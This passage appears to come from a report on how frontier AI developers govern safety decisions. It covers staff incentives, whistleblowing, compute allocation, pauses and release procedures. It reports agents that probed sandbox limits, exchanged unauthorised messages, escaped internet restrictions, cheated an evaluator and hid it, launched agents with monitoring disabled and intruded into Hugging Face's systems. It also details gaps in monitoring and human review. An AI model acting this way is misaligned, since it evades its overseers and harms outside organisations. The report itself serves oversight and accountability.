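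One engineer can hardly move the share price by working faster, so equity gives an individual little reason to cut corners. It gives them more reason to avoid a quarrel with their employer, or to resent a colleague who delays a launch. The timing of share sales could strengthen these motives. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% once the company publishes its results for 2026, so many of them will care a good deal about how investors react to those results.

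Wealth can also make employees more independent, because someone who has sold several million dollars of stock can afford to resign. Resigning is easier once the company is publicly listed, since former employees no longer need its permission to sell their shares.

### What executives and founders hold

Executives have much more at stake. Anthropic granted its finance chief, Krishna Rao, 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each. At the offering price, his gain was about $1.1 billion, and each $1 rise in the share price adds $14 million.

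Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about 3.3 million shares in the listing, for roughly $250 million at $74 a share by TechCrunch's estimate, and to keep about 3.2% of the Class A stock. In January 2026, the founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion at the time, as Fortune (2026) reported. By the listing, the pledged 80% was worth a combined $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Giving that away would leave each founder about $4 billion.

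The pledge is not binding, and Anthropic's listing documents state that the founders can withdraw it, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). The nearest precedent is the Giving Pledge, whose signers, including Musk and Zuckerberg, promise to donate at least half of their fortunes. The combined wealth of its original American members grew by 283% in 15 years, and much of what they gave went to private foundations, according to research in Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Members have a lifetime to keep their promise, so their growing fortunes don't prove bad faith, but they do show that even a sincere donor can wait a long time to give.

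Some of Anthropic's employees made a firmer commitment. Under an early scheme, they could pledge up to half of their equity to charity, and the company would match their donations three to one. Once a donor has moved shares into a charitable fund, taking them back is much harder than going back on a promise.

Even if every founder kept their pledge to donate, they would still have some incentive to grow the company. If the share price fell by 10%, a founder with $20 billion of stock would lose $2 billion, made up of $400 million they would have kept and $1.6 billion they would have given to causes they care about. Takvim reports that early staff hoped to spend their wealth on reducing the existential risks of AI. A donor with that plan may want the company to grow quickly because the money would do so much good.

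Power, reputation and belief in the technology can motivate executives to pursue growth, just as shares can. At OpenAI, Brockman's stake is worth billions, but Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and he received none in the 2025 restructuring. He has still pursued growth at least as hard as executives who own billions in stock.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company or disclose that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing all their vested equity, which employees ordinarily keep when they resign. For many, this equity was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

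Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, including the papers that set up the holding company for staff equity. Altman had signed these papers in April 2023, and they gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or bar them from share sales. He may not have read every clause he signed, but the power was in these founding papers as well as in a form drafted by someone in human resources.

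OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from their promises, except those whose agreements bound both sides. In June 2024 CNBC reported on a less overt form of pressure. In earlier share sales, former employees could sell at most $2 million of stock, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI said it would now treat both groups alike.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that made little difference to its effect on speech, because an employee deciding whether to criticise the company had to consider what it could do. Anyone who had signed also could not warn the next person. The agreements distort the public record from before 2024 as well, because former staff who said nothing may have been content or may have been protecting their savings.

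### Resignations and open letters

Jan Leike resigned the same week *Vox* published its first story. He and Sutskever, who also left, had led OpenAI's research on controlling systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic within two weeks.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in his letter that it was hard to let values govern actions there.

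Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on pretraining rather than safety and had also worked at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that he accused the developers of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards systems that improve themselves. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up that much money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it can't show that he was right.

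His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's methods for making its models safe, also thinks the danger is serious. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but he has stayed at the company. Outsiders who treat resignations as a measure of concern will therefore miss employees who are just as worried but think they can do more from inside.

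Staff have also acted as a group. On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. They asked developers to stop punishing staff who criticise them over risk, to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board and regulators, and to let staff go public if that failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

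More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later, probably at less risk. Their letter did not accuse any employer of wrongdoing, and slowing the whole industry would not make one company lose its lead. Still, the signers were a minority of the industry's staff, since Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees that autumn. By contrast, the 2023 letter that brought Altman back had the support of nine in ten OpenAI employees within a day. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's staff faced an emergency at their own company, but it suggests that employees unite more readily to save their company than to slow it down.

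### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Illinois's Senate Bill 315 contains matching provisions.

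The California act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might leave out a pretraining researcher such as Coxon. It does not protect posts on social media or conversations with journalists. Leike and Coxon complained that their companies were moving too fast, but that complaint does not describe a broken rule or, in most cases, a specific danger. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report something illegal.

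Federal law mainly protects people who report fraud on investors. Companies cannot legally stop anyone from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a person whose information leads to a large penalty can receive 10% to 30% of it. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up such rewards and to get the company's consent before talking to regulators. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

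Employees gain more federal protection when their company goes public, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids public companies to punish employees who report suspected securities fraud. An Anthropic engineer now has a federal claim if the company fires them for reporting their belief that it misled shareholders about a model's safeguards, but may not have one if they report only that the model is dangerous. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report serious dangers as well as violations, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

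### What the companies promise their staff

The Future of Life Institute asked developers sixteen questions about whistleblowing for its July 2026 index. It used their answers and published policies to score each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, grouped into five areas. The table shows the overall averages and the results for four of the areas.

| Developer | Overall | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | AI safety concerns |
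|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Google | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score can mean a bad policy or an undisclosed one. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full policy. Google skipped the whistleblowing questions in 2026, saying nothing had changed, and xAI's score is based on its answers from the previous year.

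The differences between the top three matter more than their averages. Anthropic's policy explicitly covers breaches of its safety framework, but the Institute found no separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which is an odd gap at a company whose founders hold most of the power. OpenAI has such a channel and is the only one of the five with full marks for acknowledging reports within a week. However, when the Institute asked which concerns its policy covers, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic and Meta, did not select misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public.

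OpenAI also told the Institute that its confidentiality clauses could still limit some public disclosures, although they allow reports to regulators. OpenAI no longer uses clauses that bar criticism of the company, except where both sides agree to one. Anthropic renounced such clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, two months after OpenAI backed away from them.

None of the five scored any points for watching for retaliation after an investigation ends, or for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly figures on whistleblowing. Without similar figures from frontier developers, outsiders can't tell how many reports an anonymous hotline received last year, if any.

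A company's conduct can also contradict a decent policy. Meta scored 8 for its AI provisions, but it has gone to arbitration to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach of an agreement not to disparage Meta. At OpenAI, executive Ryan Beiermeister opposed a plan for erotic content in ChatGPT and lost her job in January 2026. The company cited sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denied. Outsiders cannot settle such a dispute, and other employees may conclude that objecting is risky.

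### Can responsible people make up an irresponsible company?

Critics of the developers sometimes argue that a company can behave recklessly even if everyone in it is decent. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a company that follows its financial interests has no more reason to fear a worldwide catastrophe than to fear bankruptcy. Its employees have more reason to fear the catastrophe, but they affect the company's decisions only if they join, stay and are listened to. Each of these steps can exclude worried people without anyone intending it.

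Suppose that 40 of 100 qualified candidates think a developer's work is dangerous, and half of those 40 refuse to join.

| Stage | Worried | Not worried | Worried, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| New employees | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Still there after a few years | 12 | 54 | 18% |
| Willing to object openly | 4 | | 6% |

Management would hear from 6% of its staff about a worry that 40% of qualified people share, without having fired anyone or rejected any applicant for their views. An executive could honestly but wrongly conclude from how few staff raised it that they were satisfied.

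Some evidence supports each step, though nobody has measured how large each one is. Leike, Sharma and Coxon left. Many of the employees who confided in Gladstone AI did not speak publicly because they feared losing their influence. Gladstone's chief executive told Perrigo that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned.

Hiring can also select in the opposite direction. Anthropic attracted people because they were worried about AI, and at least 50 of its current and former employees have pledged a tenth of their income to charity, according to Takvim. When Leike moved there from OpenAI, he probably made Anthropic a little more cautious and OpenAI a little less so. But Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four in five of its staff joined during those 21 months, when the job also offered a good chance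 of becoming rich.

Worried employees who stay usually have a respectable argument that less careful rivals would take their company's place if it slowed down or failed. This may be true of one developer, but people at several developers believe it about their own employer, and they can't all be right. The belief is also convenient, since it lets employees stay with a clear conscience while their stock vests.

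Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a remedy based on Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. For AI, they want every important decision challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going ahead. A developer that pays everyone in stock has almost no such employees. It could pay its reviewers in cash instead, but it would then have to recruit careful people for a job that might leave them poorer than administrative assistants who are paid in stock.

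## Decisions on research, training and internal use

Executives decide how many safety researchers to employ and how much computing power to give them, often long before anyone discusses a release. Safety researchers without computing power for experiments can achieve little, even if they are free to speak.

### Dividing computing power and staff

Brockman said in a 2025 interview that Altman and OpenAI's head of applications divided the company's chips between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then allocated research's share among projects. No law required them to reserve any of it for safety.

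In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to Superalignment, a research team led by Sutskever and Leike. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything near this amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned.

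The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fixed amount of computing and not a share of whatever OpenAI acquired later. OpenAI's finance chief has put the company's computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. The comparison is rough, since "secured" may have included chips on order, but it suggests that OpenAI could have kept the promise and still given the team a very small part of its computing by 2025.

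Outsiders have no regular way to check what share of its computing power a developer gives to safety. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, planned to include this check in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, which also tests models for developers, reports that the check dropped out of the assessment midway.

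eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead as extra computing during development. Even on that reading, the money pays for watching models, not for research on making them safer, so it does not make up for the promise of 2023.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reportedly counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four developers, or 3.4%. The numbers ranged from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI. She thought investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Any such count depends on who qualifies as safety staff, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

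Job advertisements give some idea of where the companies want to grow. Over about a year, the share of open roles in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, an industry research group. These increases don't show that safety teams shrank, and a single advertisement may lead to several hires or none.

Executives can also move people quickly. OpenAI redirected staff to security, safety and alignment during its summer pause. In November, Anthropic moved 100 or more employees, about 2% of its workforce, to safety work. Both moves accompanied a delay to training, so they are weak evidence of how the companies normally divide their staff.

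### Approving a training run

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so whoever approves a training run has to rely on forecasts and on tests of earlier models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The group mainly advises on deployment, but if a model in development reaches the critical capability level, OpenAI must also reduce the risks of developing it, whether or not it plans to release the model.

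Governments have asked developers to report large training runs but have not required them to get permission. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report their largest runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. European law requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation.

An approval can also become outdated during a training run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion. As the run went on, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and exchanged messages without permission, and training reinforced the probing. OpenAI noticed these trends only when it reviewed the records. It now plans to set thresholds during reinforcement learning, with three possible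 responses: contain the problem immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run.

Some researchers want developers to write a safety case before they train a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them for regulators. For a training run, the developer might argue that an agent probably can't leave its environment, that monitors would catch it if it did, and that staff would then stop it in time.

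Suppose that each of these protections fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But suppose that one time in twenty, a single cause defeats all of them, for example because an agent gains administrator access and switches off the monitors. The chance of total failure is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

That is about 50 times higher, although each protection looks nearly as reliable as before when tested separately. A safety case that multiplies three small failure probabilities therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent. In its technical report on the intrusion, OpenAI draws the same lesson for security and recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

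OpenAI came close to using a safety case in August 2026. Before restarting its largest training run, it ran smaller-scale training and tests to check its safeguards and collect evidence about how its models behaved. It then restarted the run, saying it had met new safety and security requirements. These requirements were a real condition on training, but OpenAI wrote them and judged for itself whether it had met them.

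### Using a model inside the company

AI developers now use agents internally on a very large scale. According to company figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

The managers who need a new model usually decide whether staff can use it. In early 2026, Anthropic added a 24-hour review of an early version of Mythos for signs of misconduct before giving staff wide access, according to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model). Reviewing the model before wide use helps, but a day is a short time to examine a model that thousands of agents will soon run on.

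California's Senate Bill 53 covers this stage more directly than most laws. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of these risks. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit this law and the European code. Neither the summary requirement nor OpenAI's framework makes internal use conditional on an official's approval.

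Customers may get a better-protected model than the company's own researchers do. OpenAI ran the July evaluations without its product safeguards because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It later found that agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often in the same evaluation when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That result comes from OpenAI's own tests, but it suggests that the intrusion depended heavily on the conditions staff had chosen.

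OpenAI had also monitored its internal coding agents more closely than its research runs. Its monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before it acts), did not run on the July evaluations. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

Monitoring coverage still has gaps. Anthropic's published figures concern only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI reports monitoring most but not all settings. Pistillo and colleagues add that some of OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled.

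### Deciding what counts as an incident

Staff who see something odd must decide whether to call it an incident, and that decision determines who hears of it. Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The definition covers both a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, but the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, according to the UN panel's brief recounted by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Lawyers could argue over whether that met the definition.

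OpenAI's staff had several chances to raise the alarm before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, between 11 and 13 July 2026.

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | Did not get the warning to the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | On-call staff | A security alert, which they traced to agents in a cyber evaluation | Advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
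| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken over a shared internal service, which had crashed | Rebuilt the service; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Security staff | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping evaluation runs |
| 20 July | Investigators at both companies | The same credentials and accounts in both investigations | Established that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

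The advice of 27 June matters most, because the people who gave it already knew that the agents were exchanging messages and had a chance to stop the run two weeks before the intrusion. They may have misread the signs because the run was a test of hacking skill, where attempted break-ins look normal. The leaders who handled the July outage saw serious damage but did not know about the message board, and no group combined what the others had seen.

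OpenAI trained the model that drove the intrusion during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access, so an earlier response might have changed how the model behaved as well as what it could access.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors for later reviews using what it learned from the same incident, and they may do worse on the next one. A warning is also of limited use if the people who receive it decide the run can continue, as they did in June.

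Hugging Face learned of the attack through its own investigation and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July and promised a technical report. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies wanted more detail, that Brockman had avoided journalists' questions and that OpenAI had given no date for the report. The report appeared on 26 August.

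OpenAI blames weak escalation for part of the failure. It promises clearer rules on which warnings staff must pass on, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. According to the technical report, OpenAI also still has to clarify who decides whether to notify outsiders and who approves restoration. An engineer who wanted to stop the run in June would have had no clear rule on who could do so.

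### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI has not named anyone who ordered a pause. Responders shut down parts of the compromised system in the first hours of 20 July, so people below the leadership could evidently stop some activities. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Teams were reporting regularly to executives by then, so an executive probably approved the decision, but the public accounts attribute it only to "OpenAI".

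OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks. Fortune (2026) called it the first time the company had paused any development over safety, and wrote that OpenAI's framework required the pause because Astra had reached the critical level. In its August announcement, however, OpenAI cited the intrusion and "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be at that level. It did not declare the threshold met until 1 September, so the framework gave executives a reason to pause before it clearly required them to.

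Under that framework, the decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership. No public evidence shows that the Safety and Security Committee ordered the pause, and the US government did not order it. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest run was still on hold while it gathered evidence. The restart came on 28 August. OpenAI has also not said who decided that this evidence was sufficient, or whether anyone disagreed.

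Pistillo and colleagues report that on 20 September an agent in another training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. If this alert was in OpenAI's most severe category, staff missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours. Detection was much faster than in May, when the warning took weeks to reach the right people, and most of the delay now came from deciding to stop the run.

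OpenAI stopped the affected run and then announced a pause on all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked this pause to the September escape, while AP linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI again did not say who gave the order. It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, but it is unclear whether it has resumed. Its research organisation was using agents heavily in November, so work with tools was continuing, though some or all of those agents may have run on less capable models that the pause did not cover.

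Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic credited its guardrails with preventing the kind of misconduct that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Some of this activity dated back to April. Anthropic had therefore also held evidence of an intrusion for months without recognising it, although it searched voluntarily once it knew from OpenAI's case what to look for.

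Anthropic's summer pauses were narrower than OpenAI's because they covered only particular tests and training environments. Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run in November was broader and came before the model existed, when a delay is usually least disruptive. Amodei announced that delay himself, so outsiders know whom to ask about it.

### Handing research decisions to AI agents

People can stop a run only if they are still following it. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents a "handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. More than 90% of the work is at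 this level or at least the one below, where agents do large parts under close direction. Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

Developers have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make such a session five times faster, while doubling the agent's speed would shorten it by only 10%. The gain from removing the wait would be smaller if one person already supervises many sessions at once, but a manager racing a rival will still see human approval as the slowest step.

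Pistillo and colleagues judge that the companies have almost finished handing over the work itself, and review is following quickly. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 million and 100 million. People read about 50 of them:

50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005%, and 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%

Anthropic does not publish the total, so Pistillo and colleagues worked out this range themselves. The range covers only one internal platform. For OpenAI, they infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

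Reading only a tiny share of transcripts is not alarming in itself, because most are harmless. The number of serious cases that reach a person matters more. Suppose that monitors raise 100,000 flags a week, of which 60 are serious. Reviewers who picked 50 flags a week at random would come across one serious case about every 33 weeks. At Anthropic, AI models filter and summarise the flags first, which should do far better than random picking, but the company "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or of the human review. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people, as American airport security does with images of fake weapons. Outsiders would learn much more from that count than from the share of transcripts read.

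Their report is less consistent about who makes decisions. In the summary, they warn that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, and they cite the 26% figure. In the main text, they find that people still set the overall direction and make the important decisions on whether to proceed. The main text fits the evidence better, since people approve the results even when Claude "leads" the work.

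Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the companies' figures. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and outsiders cannot repeat the rating without the underlying records. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

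Counting code can overstate how much faster a company is doing research. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers were working, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every experiment needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, then making coding instant would let the researcher run at most twice as many experiments. Any increase in code beyond that would have to come from code that the experiments did not need, or from a change in how researchers work.

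METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic came closer to measuring progress itself. METR judged that internal AI systems were probably helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, as Pistillo and colleagues report. But most of the decisive evidence was blacked out in the published version.

These disputes leave open whether the acceleration is large or modest. They matter less for deciding who should hold stop authority, because a person can lose track of research that is only somewhat faster. Formal approval may not help much. In 86% of cases in a recent trial by Anthropic researchers, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it has not said which ones.

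## Decisions to release a model, and who can overrule them

Developers' safety frameworks describe the decision to release a model in more detail than any that comes before it. OpenAI's is the most explicit about who recommends, who decides and who can reverse the decision.

### How a release moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers any new or changed release that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability in one of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI improving itself. A release then goes through these steps:

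1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out how much a determined attacker could get from it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or reviews by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
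4. The group recommends the release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision.

The Safety Advisory Group has expertise but little independence. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The chief executive or his delegate can decide without the group's participation, so its members can't block a release by withholding their advice. They are also supposed to keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

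However, an executive who ignored the group would leave evidence, because OpenAI must document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with some limits for highly sensitive material.

OpenAI's framework is less specific about oversight of the chief executive's decisions. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, but only the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's later agreement with California lets the committee itself halt a release, but outsiders can't tell whether the chief executive must wait for the committee before every release.

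A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies the same procedure to the company's legal duties. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must reduce it to an acceptable level with further safeguards before releasing the model. It must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. For details of who decides, the document refers to the 2025 framework, under which the chief executive can accept "any residual risks". The person who approves the release therefore also makes management's final decision on how much risk is acceptable.

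OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's current practice. Staff carry out a safety review at each stage, the advisory group may review their conclusions, and the committee oversees the process. "May" is weaker than the 2025 wording, under which the group receives the test results of every covered model.

### The other four developers

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. Under the 2025 version of that policy, staff reported to them on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the two had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. The February 2026 rewrite relies more on regular risk reports that cover the company's models together.

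Requiring a second person to approve a release is useful only if that person might refuse. Anthropic's first two responsible scaling officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. Unlike a junior compliance officer, they had the standing to disagree with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but their founders' shareholdings also gave them a financial interest in the company's success.

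Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company can then make the model generally available only after one of its internal councils, or a similar body at Google, finds the case adequate. This gives the council a stronger role than OpenAI's advisory group has, because the council's approval is a condition of release. But senior executives could still overrule the council.

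Under Meta's 2025 framework, research and product teams assess the risk that remains after safeguards, with other reviewers joining as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework is the least specific. The company intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each main danger, but the framework does not identify who approves a release. It also describes shutting down a running system if leaving it on would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

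The table is based on the 2025 frameworks and on the powers of each company's owners and directors.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can stop a release | Has anyone used this power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | The Safety and Security Committee; the foundation's board | Yes. The committee requested two delays, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
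| Anthropic | Staff, with internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Either of them, in principle; the board; the trust, by replacing directors | The company withheld Mythos from general release. No known use by the board or trust |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and research teams | Internal councils of executives | The councils, unless senior executives overrule them | No known case under the framework |
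| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | The leadership team; Zuckerberg, through his control of the board | Meta delayed a Muse model, by Zuckerberg's account |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Musk | No known case |

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has a body outside management with explicit power to stop a particular release. Directors at the other four would have to rely on their general authority over the company, and at Meta and xAI they would be opposing the person who can replace them.

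### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested these rules with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the critical level. In one test described in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. In another, it combined flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain greater privileges.

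OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it critical. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing code to show that an attack works. OpenAI initially reserved those abilities for a small group of testers and planned to offer them later to more people doing defensive work.

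The framework allows this kind of release. The advisory group can recommend different conditions instead of a simple yes or no, and one safeguard it may consider is limiting dangerous abilities to people who are unlikely to misuse them. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the restriction would also stop some businesses and agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems. The commercial cost was probably modest, since most customers don't need a model to write attacks.

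OpenAI did not follow the framework in one important respect. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was still rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI then rated Astra under the old version. The posts from 7 October to 9 November listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page do not include a new version.

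The 2025 framework contains little detail on what is required for a "critical" model. Its required security practices and examples of safeguards are for the level below, "high". OpenAI set stricter requirements over the summer and described many of them publicly, so it did not release Astra under the old standards. But it was still working out those requirements while preparing the model for release, so outsiders had no standard fixed in advance for judging OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

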